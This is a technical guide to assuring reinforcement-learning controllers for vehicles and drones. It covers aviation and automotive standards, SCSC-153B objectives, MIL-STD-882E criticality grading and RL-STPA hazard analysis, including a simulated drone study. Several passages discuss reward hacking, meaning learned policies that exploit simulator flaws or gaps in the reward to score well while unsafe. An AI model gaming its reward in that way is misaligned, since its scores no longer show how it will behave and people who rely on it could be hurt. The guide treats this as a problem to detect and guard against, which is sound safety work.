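In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which gives applicants early guidance on what the agency will expect. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without labelled answers), with the model frozen before approval, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal rulemaking proposal on the trustworthiness of AI.

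SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been drafting a joint process standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. They too started with supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, as did the 2021 white paper by Delseny and colleagues. Since both efforts are still developing, an applicant should confirm the current limits with the authority before planning around them.

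A policy that learned in a simulator and was then frozen meets one of these conditions and fails the other. To try to meet the other, a team might record what the policy does in a million situations and train a second network to imitate it by supervised learning. The team could then inspect a data set with a "correct" answer for every input, but those answers would be the policy's own choices. To justify them, the team would have to show that the policy acts safely in those situations, which is the task it hoped to avoid. The imitation also adds its own errors. It may still be worthwhile if the second network is small enough to analyse, but the use of supervised learning is not enough to justify the network's safety.

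For a learned flight controller, an applicant can at best adapt the data-management and learning activities in the aviation documents. The applicant has to propose equivalent activities for the reward function and the training environment, and get the authority to agree to them early, because a rejection after training could mean starting again.

### SCSC-153B and its objectives

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022; SCSC-153B) is guidance for all industries, not a standard. Its publisher, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is a professional network of engineers, researchers and regulators. The guidance divides an autonomous system into computation, architecture and platform levels. In a self-driving car, route planning is a computation, the car is the platform, and checks on the planned route belong to the architecture that connects the two. The guidance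 lists objectives for each level and suggests optional ways of meeting them. SCSC expects the team to provide evidence for each objective or justify treating it superficially. The guidance also illustrates how the activities might vary with criticality.

The 2022 edition added notes on reinforcement learning to many of the objectives. It also reworded objective ARC1-2, which in the 2020 edition referred to "training, test and verification data". The guidance acknowledges that this phrase implied supervised learning. The objective now reads "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", so a team can apply it to an agent trained in a simulator without a data set split into training, test and verification portions.

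The change leaves a difficulty because the authors' suggestions for detecting inconsistent inputs still start from stored training, test and verification data. The simplest is to record the minimum and maximum of each input and flag any value outside those limits, but the authors point out that large regions inside the limits may contain no examples. Reinforcement learning tends to create such regions. For example, once a braking policy becomes competent, it slows down early, so it is rarely 10 metres from a lorry while travelling at 35 metres per second. Its data will still include each value separately, so the check raises no alarm when a sensor fault or another driver produces the combination.

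The phrase "training inputs" also needs a definition. Early in training, the policy may have reached that dangerous combination many times and crashed. Those visits are literally training inputs, but they don't show that the final policy handles the situation well. A team that adopts the objective should log which states the agent visited and when, and test the final policy in the states that only earlier versions reached.

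SCSC keeps the wording of most other objectives and explains how to interpret it for reinforcement learning. For example, it applies "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately" to the link between the agent and its environment. The team has to ensure that the agent explores the combinations of states and actions adequately, which may mean trying the same combination repeatedly when the reward varies by chance. The team must also put the training environment under configuration management, so that nobody accidentally changes a setting such as the friction of the simulated road, and the team knows which version the policy was trained on. If software divides a continuous measurement into bands before the policy receives it, the team must confirm that the division contains no errors.

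For a team diagnosing a badly behaved policy, the most useful part of the guidance is its treatment of rewards. It puts an environment that returns an incorrect reward under a different objective from a reward that does not encourage the desired behaviour. In the York team's simulation, a collision detector that missed glancing contact with the obstacle would be a problem of the first sort, because the environment would fail to apply the large penalty the designers intended. A penalty small enough to make a collision worthwhile would be a problem of the second sort, even if the simulator always applied it correctly. Engineers can find the missed collisions by testing the simulator against known cases, but to find the poorly chosen penalty they have to compare the reward function with the safety requirements.

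The guidance lists reward hacking as a typical error that the team must guard against, and also discusses it under the objective "Algorithm performance is measured objectively." It is particularly concerned with policies that exploit limitations of a simulator that will not exist in the real world. It suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another, but warns that maintaining two is expensive and that their results may be hard to compare. Using two simulators also helps only where their flaws differ. If both use the same supplier's tyre model, a policy that relies on the model's unrealistic grip will do well in both.

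Under the same objective, the paper states that the reward function encapsulates the desired performance. This is too generous, because a reward function can omit a safety requirement. If the evaluation uses the same reward, testing in a second simulator will expose tricks that depend on the first simulator, but not a fault in the reward. A policy that drives too close to cyclists because the reward doesn't penalize it will score equally well in both. The team should evaluate the policy in the second simulator using measures taken from the safety requirements, such as the smallest distance to a cyclist on each run.

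### Counting states, and learning in service

Two parts of the guidance are of limited use for policies of realistic size, and one is its measure of test coverage. Because code coverage is so uninformative about a network, a team will need a substitute. SCSC offers one "in a simple sense", which is the number of state-action pairs tried. That works for a policy with 400 states. But if each of the York vehicle's 48 readings had only ten possible values, there would be $10^{48}$ combinations before counting actions. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take $10^{42}$ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Many combinations are physically impossible, but excluding them would still leave far too many to test.

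The measure also fails to separate exploration from verification. During training, the agent should try many actions in each state to find the best one. A frozen policy that always chooses the same action in a given state will never use the others, so the team learns little about the product by testing them. The team needs to cover the sequences of situations that the finished policy can get into.

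The general discussion of the same objective includes a more practical suggestion, which is to sort scenarios by characteristics such as weather, road type and traffic level and cover combinations of them. Five kinds of weather, six road types and four traffic levels give 120 combinations, but covering only every pair of values takes at least 30 scenarios. Each scenario also tests a sequence of decisions, because it lasts for some time. The team still has to show that it chose the right characteristics, since tests could cover every combination of weather, road type and traffic level without including a half-hidden cyclist.

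The guidance is also weak on learning in service. It has some sensible precautions, such as letting the algorithm learn only from inputs sufficiently similar to those it has already seen, so that its range expands gradually. It also has an objective against inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations. But it lists the relationship between adaptation and algorithms that keep learning in operation as a known issue, and calls it "somewhat opaque". Expanding the range of inputs gradually also doesn't limit how much behaviour changes, since one update to the weights can alter what the policy does in long-familiar situations.

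One proposed monitor would detect a mismatch between training and operation by comparing the rewards seen in service with those established during training. A frozen policy doesn't need a reward to choose its actions, so the team would have to build the reward calculation into the vehicle just for the monitor. In the York simulation, the software can always determine whether the vehicle is inside an unsafe zone. A real vehicle would have to infer this from the same fallible sensors that the policy uses, so a sensor failure that causes the policy to miss an obstacle might cause the monitor to miss it too.

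The guidance says that its objectives have a stronger theoretical basis than a practical one and are not considered "proven through use". A team can cite them as a considered list of questions from experts in the field, but not as proof that answering the questions makes a system safe.

### Which editions to use

The table sets out the position in late 2026.

| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning in scope? | Main activities | Left to the team |
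|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024; revision planned | Yes, without method-specific detail | AI safety life cycle and assurance argument | Treatment of the reward, simulator and control loop |
| TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Yes, through its general scope | Classification and guidance; no requirements | Choice and justification of every activity |
| TS 22440 | In development | Yes, unless a clause specifies otherwise | Requirements, guidance and examples | Everything, until publication |
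| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Yes, as part of an autonomous product | Safety case for the product | Methods for producing the evidence |
| EASA concept paper | Second issue, 2024; rulemaking under way | No | Learning assurance and data management | Equivalents agreed with the authority |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint drafting project | Not in the initial scope | Development process for aviation products | Equivalents agreed with the authority |
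| SCSC-153B | 2022; later edition exists | Yes, with specific notes | Objectives with suggested approaches | Coverage measures and most of the method for learning in service |

SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, dated 2 February 2024, is the later edition of the Club's guidance. It is easy to miss because the group's web page, SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, presents the third version. V4's abstract does not mention reinforcement learning. A team that quotes an objective in its safety case should name the edition and check the wording in V4.

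ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision and plans to replace it with a series of standards. In March 2026 it received the proposal for the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, which will define the series' terms and concepts. ISO has since registered this part as a project to produce a full international standard. The second part, also registered, is to contain general requirements that do not depend on the AI technology or the application. ISO intends later parts to refine these requirements for specific AI methods, such as machine learning. A separate project, begun on 2 June 2026, will apply the existing ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

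This structure leaves room for a part on reinforcement learning, but ISO's published scopes do not include one, and no other standards body appears to have announced a standard for it. The closest thing to a dedicated procedure is AMLAS-RL, a university research method that Imrie and colleagues proposed in 2025, so a team that uses it also has to justify that choice to its assessor.

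## How assurance activities are extracted and graded by risk

A team that borrows an activity from AMLAS-RL, or replaces one in ISO 26262, needs a rule that permits the change and a way to decide how much work is enough. Existing safety standards provide both, although they were written with ordinary software in mind.

Part 2 of ISO 26262, which covers safety management, lets a project omit a safety activity or perform it differently. The team must enter the change in its safety plan and explain why the result still achieves functional safety. The plan then goes to a reviewer, who must be more independent of the project at higher ASILs. Teams can also replace a method in the Part 6 tables with an unlisted one if they explain how the replacement meets the same requirement.

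SCSC observes that safety standards typically allow tailoring so that engineers can put more effort into high-criticality items without overburdening the rest. This suits a team that could do an activity but would gain little from it. But a team with a learned policy often wants to change an activity because it can't do it, and the policy may be the most critical software in the vehicle.

In American defence projects, tailoring begins with the contract. If a contract requires MIL-STD-882E but specifies no tasks, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory. These contain the definitions and general requirements, including the rules for grading software. The supplier must perform the standard's numbered tasks, which cover management, analysis, evaluation and verification, only if the contract specifies them. A customer who wants extra work on a learned policy therefore has to write it into the contract,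 preferably before training starts.

### From severity and control to a level of rigor

MIL-STD-882E rates hardware risk by combining the severity of a mishap with its probability. Engineers can rarely estimate reliably how likely a particular software function is to fail, so for software the standard replaces probability with the software control category, which measures how much the software can do before a person or another mechanism can stop it. Category and severity together give the software criticality index, from 1 (most critical) to 5.

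| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can reliably intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
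| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor (LOR) tasks. At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 leaves out the code analysis, and index 3 also leaves out the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. At index 5, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no effect on safety, the team does no further safety work on it.

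*JS-SSA-IG Rev. B* (2018), an implementation guide for the armed services, has the team assign an index to each software function rather than to the whole system. This is awkward when one network performs several functions. If a policy both brakes and chooses a fuel-saving speed, the two functions may have different indices but share the same weights. The team can't train only some of those weights more carefully, so the whole network should take the stricter index.

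Suppose a driverless army lorry has a learned, frozen braking policy, and one hazard is that the lorry brakes hard on a clear road with a crewed vehicle close behind. Someone could die, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the policy's commands go straight to the brakes, the policy belongs in category 1 and its index is 1.

The team might add a hand-written checker that blocks hard braking unless a separate radar also detects an obstacle. If the checker always acts in time, the policy moves to category 2, but because the hazard is catastrophic, the index stays at 1 and all the tasks are still required. If the worst outcome had been a lasting partial disability, which the standard rates Critical, the same checker would have improved the index from 1 to 2.

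A second independent safeguard could limit the braking force whenever a rear-facing sensor detects a vehicle close behind. With both in place, the team could argue for category 3 and index 2, which would remove the code analysis. But the two safeguards only restrict braking, so they don't address the other hazard, failing to brake for a real obstacle, and could even cause it. The policy remains in category 1 for that hazard, and since the team must satisfy the strictest index that applies, it still has to analyse the code. To avoid this analysis, it would need safeguards that can also apply the brakes without the policy.

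Each safeguard is also safety-significant software with its own index, quite possibly 1, so the total work may increase. The advantage is that the most demanding tasks now fall on short, hand-written programs, where engineers know how to do them.

### When the highest index meets a neural network

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies this process to learned functions. Nagy and Sivapragasam worked with Loren Edwards, and all three were engineers at US Navy weapons centres. The Navy's ordnance safety office funded the research, but the paper does not represent official policy. They found no gap in the first half of the process. Severity, control category and index are the same for a learned function as for a hand-written one, because they depend on what the function could do to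 people.

At index 1, the armed services' guidance requires code-level analysis, such as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) or equivalent testing. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing the full set of tasks for a learned function would probably be impossible. A team can easily reach full coverage of a network's code, but the complete record gives no evidence about the network's behaviour and is arguably worse than a blank one.

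Nagy and Sivapragasam advise reducing either the severity of the mishap or the software's control over it, unless someone develops better methods of analysis. For catastrophic hazards, they recommend aiming for category 3. They acknowledge that this is harder with AI, because the learned function is often the only part of the system that processes the data and makes the decision. The army lorry can reach category 3 only if its safeguards have their own sensors, because a checker that used the policy's camera would fail whenever the camera did.

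They also propose extra work for any function of an "AI Type", meaning one that scores at least one point. A function gets one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they built it from samples of a larger population. A policy trained in a simulator scores two, because the simulated road only approximates real physics and the training runs include only some of the possible situations. A hand-written controller that an engineer tuned in the same simulator would also score a point, which is reasonable because it too could depend on a flaw in the simulator.

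The extra work begins with the team explaining why ordinary code could not do the job, much as Salay and Czarnecki recommended, and why the function needs so much autonomy. If neither a person nor conventional equipment can check the function, the team must document its weaknesses, the source and validity of its training data, and whether an outsider will review them. Further questions about corrupted inputs include whether the function needs training on them and whether the corrupted training examples resemble real corruption.

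Nagy and Sivapragasam developed these questions on a fictional system in which two robots must deliver hazardous packages to one person at the same time. The design uses reinforcement learning to adjust the robots' speed and direction so they arrive together. If one is late, the recipient may have left and the robot may give its package to a stranger, which counts as a catastrophic mishap. But their worked example of the detailed analysis covers a different function, a simple statistical classifier with 17 inputs and five possible answers.

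The questions about corruption would need to be more demanding for the timing policy. Suppose one robot receives a position report from the other that is ten seconds old. It changes speed, the other robot reacts, and one bad message affects many later inputs. The team would have to corrupt messages during complete simulated deliveries and measure whether the robots still arrived together, because adding corrupted examples to a data set would not reveal this effect.

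### Fourteen tasks for AI functions

*Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) expanded the proposals into fourteen LOR tasks across five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code, and test and evaluation. (A CDRL lists the documents that a supplier must deliver under a defence contract.) Many of the tasks suit a classifier better than a controller, so the last column of the table gives a judgement, not Nagy's, on how a reinforcement-learning team could use them.

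| Tasks | Stages | Content | Use for a reinforcement-learning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Requirements | Identify AI functions; justify the use of AI and its autonomy | Keep |
| 4 | Requirements, architecture, test | Discuss best practice in AI development | Keep, adding questions about the reward function |
| 5–7 | Requirements, architecture, code | Rank the inputs by importance; match them to data sources; discuss how to generate data | Reinterpret for sensor readings and the simulator |
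| 8 | Requirements, test | Set test data aside before any developer uses it | Reinterpret as reserved scenarios |
| 9 | Requirements, design, test | Tabulate expected and actual results with missing or sparse data | Reinterpret as sensor dropouts during a run |
| 10 | Design, test | Confusion matrix | Reinterpret, counting encounters |
| 11 | Design, code, test | Curves showing the trade-off between kinds of error as a threshold changes | Drop unless the design has an adjustable threshold |
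| 12 | Design | Balance underfitting against overfitting | Reinterpret by comparing familiar and reserved scenarios |
| 13–14 | Design, code, test | Subsystem hazard analysis; discuss best practice for the algorithm | Keep |

Task 10 shows how a classifier measure can still be used for a reinforcement-learning policy. A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives each right and wrong answer. A braking policy's individual commands have no known correct answers to compare against, but a complete encounter can be judged by whether there was an obstacle and whether the lorry braked hard. The team can count timely stops, failures to stop in time, needless hard braking, and clear roads on which the lorry kept going. These counts cover both hazards and, unlike an error rate per decision, show whether the policy's mistakes led to a crash.

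None of the fourteen tasks is about the reward function. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) summarises the list and separately mentions reward hacking, using the example of an office-cleaning robot that games its score, but does not link the problem to any task. A reinforcement-learning team has to add a task to compare the reward function with the safety requirements and look for ways to score well while violating them.

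Nagy grades the work by the confidence the project needs. Level 1 covers all five stages, level 2 leaves out algorithm code, level 3 also leaves out algorithm design, and level 4 also leaves out architecture. Level 5 keeps only tasks 1 to 4, which involve classification, justification and discussion but no measurements. The standard's own index similarly drops code analysis first and design analysis next. This order makes sense for ordinary software but less sense for a learned policy, because the choice of reward and training method is part of algorithm design. A team could complete level 3 without any design-stage work on these choices, which most influence the policy's behaviour, so it should review the reward function at every level.

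In the accompanying paper, Nagy has the supplier deliver an AI Development Plan containing the justifications, measurements and test plans, so that the customer has a document to enforce. But the tasks come from a fictional project, and neither the slides nor the paper compares systems developed with and without the tasks, so how much they reduce risk is unknown.

### No AI index in the standard yet

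According to Green, Air Force staff drafted a new edition of the Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter described the existing guidance on machine learning and AI as "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software safety process, but its AI criticality matrix and index were still unfinished.

In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega, from the Pentagon's systems-engineering office, reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps across the standard and was still considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt standards from outside the government. If the group recommended a revision and the responsible council approved it, the Air Force would publish 882F and then plan a further edition. The 2023 amendment, made under a programme to reduce civilian harm, did not include AI guidance. For now, a project has to grade a learned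 policy with the ordinary software matrix and negotiate any additional tasks.

A 2023 doctoral dissertation from Washington University in St. Louis proposes objectives and LOR activities specifically for reinforcement-learning subsystems, to be added to those that traditional standards require. It separates functional coverage, in which a hazard analysis identifies measures to reduce risk, from development coverage, in which LOR activities help produce a high-quality model. Its safety case uses deterministic analysis to address known unsafe scenarios and a rigorous development process to address unknown ones.

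The separation is useful because a team might have a safeguard for every hazard on its list but have trained the policy carelessly in an unrealistic simulator, or might have trained the policy carefully but failed to consider the vehicle behind.

Development coverage provides weaker support, however. It relies on the argument that a well-developed policy will probably cope when the army lorry meets a situation nobody foresaw. ISO 26262 relies on a similar inference, that rigorous work leads to fewer failures. Engineers have decades of experience with ordinary software against which to judge that inference, but much less with reinforcement learning. A team can use development coverage to explain why it expects few surprises, but it can't calculate how many there will be from a list of completed activities.

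### Tailoring the effort, not the objective

SCSC-153B is stricter about what a team may omit. SCSC notes that some schemes excuse less critical systems from certain objectives, while others keep every objective and vary the techniques. SCSC-153B keeps every objective. A low-criticality project may do less work and produce less evidence for an objective, but must still address it.

Because engineers have little experience with autonomous systems, SCSC does not claim to know exactly which techniques each level requires. Instead, it says the team should list the techniques it did not use that could plausibly have increased confidence, and explain why it left them out. For a highly critical system, the explanation must be very strong. This is a sensible rule for reinforcement learning, because a reviewer who sees only the tests a team ran may not notice that it never tried a second simulator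 unless the team has to explain why.

The team also has to state and justify separate criticality levels for the computation, the surrounding architecture and the complete platform. A learned route planner might have low criticality inside a highly critical vehicle if dependable software checks every route. SCSC warns that learned components can fail in new ways, or in familiar ways much more often. It is particularly concerned about silent failures, in which the component gives a wrong output with high confidence. A checker that acts only when the policy reports low confidence would miss these failures, so the team should not use it to justify a lower level.

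An appendix illustrates the scheme with two levels. "Basic" is the likely minimum for almost any project and suits a computation that a high-integrity subsystem monitors. "Very High" is a plausible maximum. For instance, the objective on verification coverage has one activity at Basic, which is to cover the operational inputs, and eight at Very High. The additional seven include formal methods and enough repetitions to account for random variation in rewards. SCSC has less confidence in these lists than in the objectives.

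The appendix expects validation of the test environment and performance measures that are robust against reward hacking only at the Very High level. This is wrong for reinforcement learning, because if the policy has learned to exploit the reward or the simulator, a good score isn't evidence that it works, even for a minor function. Both checks should be part of the minimum. A team with a low-criticality policy can do them with little effort by taking its performance measures from the safety requirements and comparing a few simulated stops with real ones.

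### A procedure for tailoring one activity

A team can combine these rules with Salay and colleagues' advice to work from the intent of each requirement. No standards body has endorsed this combined procedure. The example is MC/DC for the army lorry's braking policy.

1. **Find the activity's purpose.** MC/DC exists because a condition that no test has exercised on its own may conceal a fault. The team should write this down before it considers substitutes.

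2. **Keep, reinterpret, replace or drop the activity.** The team keeps MC/DC for the hand-written code around the network. For the behaviour contained in the weights, it replaces MC/DC with tests covering combinations of speed, distance, road surface and following traffic. Reinterpretation is for activities whose method still works on a different object, as when reserved data become reserved scenarios. The team may drop an activity if its purpose does not arise for a learned policy or if another activity already serves that purpose. Being unable to perform it is not enough.

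3. **Set the rigor from the hazard.** The replacement takes the ASIL or criticality index of the function it is meant to protect. At index 1, the team might test every combination of three conditions and use testers from outside the development group. At index 3, it might test every pair and let the developers run the tests. These amounts are a matter of judgement, and the team should agree them with its assessor.

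4. **Name the evidence and the pass criterion.** The evidence might be a log of every test encounter. The criterion might be that the lorry stops at least two metres short of every obstacle and never brakes hard on a clear road. The team must fix the criterion before it runs the tests, or it will be tempted to set the limit just below the results.

5. **Record the justification and the remaining gap.** The justification explains how the substitute serves the purpose from step 1. The gap is whatever the original activity would have revealed about ordinary software and the substitute does not reveal about the policy. MC/DC takes its list of conditions from the code, so nobody can forget one. The team had to think of speed, distance, surface and traffic itself, and the policy may also be sensitive to something else, such as low sun.

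6. **Get an independent review.** The reviewer should start with the stated purpose, because a team can make almost any substitute look adequate by describing the purpose narrowly. If the record says only that MC/DC "measures test coverage", then neuron coverage appears to be a perfect replacement. The reviewer should also look for plausible techniques that the team has not mentioned.

### Can a team tailor away what it cannot do?

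Critics can object that such a procedure gives a team a respectable way to avoid difficult work. The people who write the justification benefit if it is accepted, and the reviewer may know less about reinforcement learning than they do. In Nagy and Sivapragasam's list of people with a stake in the safety of an AI weapon system, the programme manager accepts safety risk under pressure to meet a military requirement, and the soldier who uses the system assumes it is safe, unaware that the safety work lacks rigor.

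MIL-STD-882E offers some protection because it counts unfinished work as risk. If the team leaves the index 1 tasks incomplete, it must document the software's contribution to system risk as High. The programme manager must then fund the missing work or prepare a formal assessment for the authority that decides whether to accept the risk. Incomplete tasks at indices 2, 3 and 4 count as Serious, Medium and Low risk. A team that admits it cannot analyse the weights of its braking policy must therefore record a High risk, which a senior official must accept by name, rather than mark the task "not applicable".

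The protection fails if the team claims that a weak substitute completes the task. Calling neuron coverage "equivalent" to MC/DC, for example, would close the item, and the official would no longer see the risk. The team can test such a claim by producing deliberately bad policies, such as one that ignores wet roads and one that brakes for shadows, and checking whether the substitute exposes them. If it exposes none, it is not a replacement. Catching them all gives the claim some support, although real faults may be subtler than planted ones.

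A team can also lower the grade itself by exaggerating its safeguards. For example, it might claim that a remote operator supervising the lorry can intervene, even though at motorway speed the lorry may have only half a second to start braking. An operator who has to notice the policy's mistake, decide what to do and press a button will usually be too late. The assessor should ask for measured reaction times before allowing any reduction in the control category, and for evidence that the safeguards do not fail together before accepting category 3.

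So the objection is sound wherever a standard or an assessor accepts "we cannot do this" as a reason to omit an activity. It is much weaker if the activity's unmet purpose is still recorded as a risk, at the grade the hazard requires. The project can then restrict where the lorry drives, give the policy less control or use a hand-written controller. If it does none of these, someone with the authority to refuse the risk has to accept it, and that person needs to understand what the missing analysis would have shown.

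## Hazard analysis and its translation into requirements and rewards

Hazard analysis produces the list of hazards that a team uses to grade its assurance activities. The team will do no assurance work on a hazard missing from that list, however carefully it grades them. In reinforcement learning, the team can also turn the findings into penalties and training conditions, and so change the policy itself.

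Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. It therefore suits learned policies, which can cause a crash while every component works as designed.

### STPA in five steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps, with requirements derived during those steps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) also presents four steps, while *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) treats deriving requirements as a fifth.

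1. **Define the purpose.** The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths, damage or a failed mission. It then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. For the army lorry, one hazard is being too close to another vehicle to stop in time. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint, that the lorry must always keep enough distance to stop.

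2. **Model the control structure.** The team draws each controller, the actions it can command, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. A controller contains a process model, which is its internal picture of the situation, and a control algorithm, which chooses actions based on that picture.

3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each action, the team asks whether a hazard could result from not providing it, from providing it, from providing it too early, too late or out of order, or from stopping it too soon or applying it too long.

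4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The team works out why an unsafe action might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

5. **Derive safety requirements.** The team writes requirements that prevent the scenarios or limit the harm.

Under MIL-STD-882E, "the lorry brakes hard on a clear road" would count as a hazard. In STPA it is an unsafe control action, which analysts identify in step 3. A project that uses both methods should record how the entries correspond, or its two hazard lists will seem inconsistent.

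Thomas (2024) illustrates step 4 with a spacecraft landing. Vibration from the lander's deploying legs produces a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer's process model now indicates that the craft is on the ground, so the computer disables the thruster and the lander crashes. One resulting requirement is that the computer must ignore touchdown signals until the legs have finished deploying.

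### Where the control diagram stops

An engineer can examine the process model in the lander's computer. The York vehicle's network has no stored value labelled "obstacle ahead" and no line of code that compares such a value with a threshold, so an analyst has nothing to examine to determine whether the process model was wrong or the algorithm misused a correct one. If a single network converts camera images into steering commands, the diagram also has no separate boxes for perception and planning.

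A team can draw a reinforcement-learning policy as a single box in the ordinary control-structure diagram and analyse everything around it. The handbook already treats human operators this way and calls their process model a mental model, although an analyst can ask operators what they thought was happening and can't ask a policy. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that reinforcement learning needs a radically different way of modelling the control structure, and use experiments in place of that analysis. Analysts can also use the ordinary diagram to find causes that they would miss by experimenting on the policy. For example, if the policy is only safe in light wind, someone has to measure the wind and cancel flights, and the diagram would show whether that person gets a reading from the forest where the drone will fly.

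### How RL-STPA examines the policy

RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn and colleagues published in April 2026 with US Army funding, keeps the first step of STPA unchanged. The team applying it then divides the mission into phases by splitting it in time, by asking experts how the task naturally divides, or by grouping situations in which the network's internal units respond similarly. The policy still trains on the complete mission with a single reward function, so that it can learn strategies that span several phases, but the team evaluates each phase with its own test scenarios and measures.

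For each phase, the team uses the four questions from step 3 to look for unsafe actions. The team applies the questions to a behaviour, such as avoiding an obstacle, because a policy has too many individual outputs to classify one by one. Senczyszyn and colleagues expect four kinds of problem: responses that are too weak or too strong, responses at the wrong time, no response to a critical situation, and a suitable response in the wrong context.

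The team needs to define unsafe behaviour in measurable terms. A drone's policy only adjusts the flight and has no explicit "avoid obstacle" command, so the team might define "avoidance with no obstacle present" as straying more than a metre from the direct route when nothing is within five metres. Without such a definition, two people watching the same flight could disagree about whether an unsafe action occurred.

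To find loss scenarios, the team disturbs the policy's sensors, actuators and surroundings and records when it fails. The paper gives these ranges:

| What the team disturbs | Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Sensors | Blocked field of view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensors | Delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Actuators | Delayed response | 0 to 5 time steps |
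| Actuators | Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Environment | Wind | 0 to 40 mph (about 18 m/s) |
| Environment | Fog density | 0 to 1 |
| Environment | Moving obstacles | No range given |

A team has to translate these into physical terms for its own vehicle. If a drone's sensors produce 20 frames a second, a delay of five frames is a quarter of a second. At 15 metres per second, the drone travels 3.75 metres in that time and could easily hit a tree.

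The method searches a grid of disturbance values that grows quickly with the number of disturbances. Five values for each of the seven numerical disturbances give $5^7 = 78{,}125$ combinations, or more than 1.5 million flights at 20 flights each. Varying one disturbance at a time needs only 700 flights, but would miss any crash that requires both wind and a delayed sensor reading. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest concentrating the samples on critical regions, and list the amount of computation required as a limitation of the method.

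The findings lead to operating limits, which restrict the conditions in which the team may use the policy, and training changes, which are intended to improve it. For a drone that lands badly in wind, the team might train it in more varied wind, penalise hard touchdowns, or gradually increase the wind during training (curriculum learning). The team then repeats the analysis on the new policy, starting from the division into phases, until the remaining scenarios are acceptable.

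### The drone study

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated quadrotor, modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, that delivers packages in a forest. The quadrotor carries a laser range sensor, satellite positioning and an inertial sensor. The requirements are a top speed of 15 metres per second, delivery within 0.5 metres of the target and at least 0.25 metres of clearance from obstacles.

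The analysis lists four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure. The three hazards are that the drone violates the minimum separation, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The only two constraints concern separation. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision. The handbook recommends inverting every hazard, which would have produced constraints for the other two hazards as well.

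The researchers trained the policy for 20 million time steps with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a discount factor of 0.99. They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, and presented results for obstacle avoidance. In this test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and must reach the same distance on the other side.

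The study identifies four unsafe actions: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, avoids one that is not there, starts avoiding one too late, or does not turn strongly enough to keep its distance. The second leads to the excessive-manoeuvre hazard. The study has no constraint for that hazard, so a tester would have no criterion for failing the drone on it.

With one tree and no wind, the drone succeeded in all 20 flights. With a cluster of three trees, it succeeded in 90%. With one tree and wind, the success rate fell from 100% at 2.25 metres per second to 95% at 4.5, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to avoidance responses of the wrong strength. In wind, these were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

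The team responded by adding training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper leaves the results of retraining to future work. The only figure for retraining comes from the team's earlier slides, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, which report an improvement from 55% to 95% after wind was added to the training. The slides label the 55% case "heavy wind", but the paper reports 55% for medium wind and 40% for heavy wind, so the improvement presumably applies to wind of 9 metres per second.

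### What the drone results leave open

The paper and the slides also differ on separation, which matters more than the wind label. According to the slides, the drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline flights, but according to the paper it violated the minimum without coming to harm. If the paper is right, the 100% success rate includes flights in which the first hazard on the list occurred, so the measure of success does not test the main safety constraint.

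The paper nevertheless concludes that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The policy had already failed by the study's own 0.25-metre rule in still air beside a single tree. A team using RL-STPA should report each flight's smallest distance to an obstacle as well as the success rate. Twenty flights per condition are also too few to support a claim about rare collisions.

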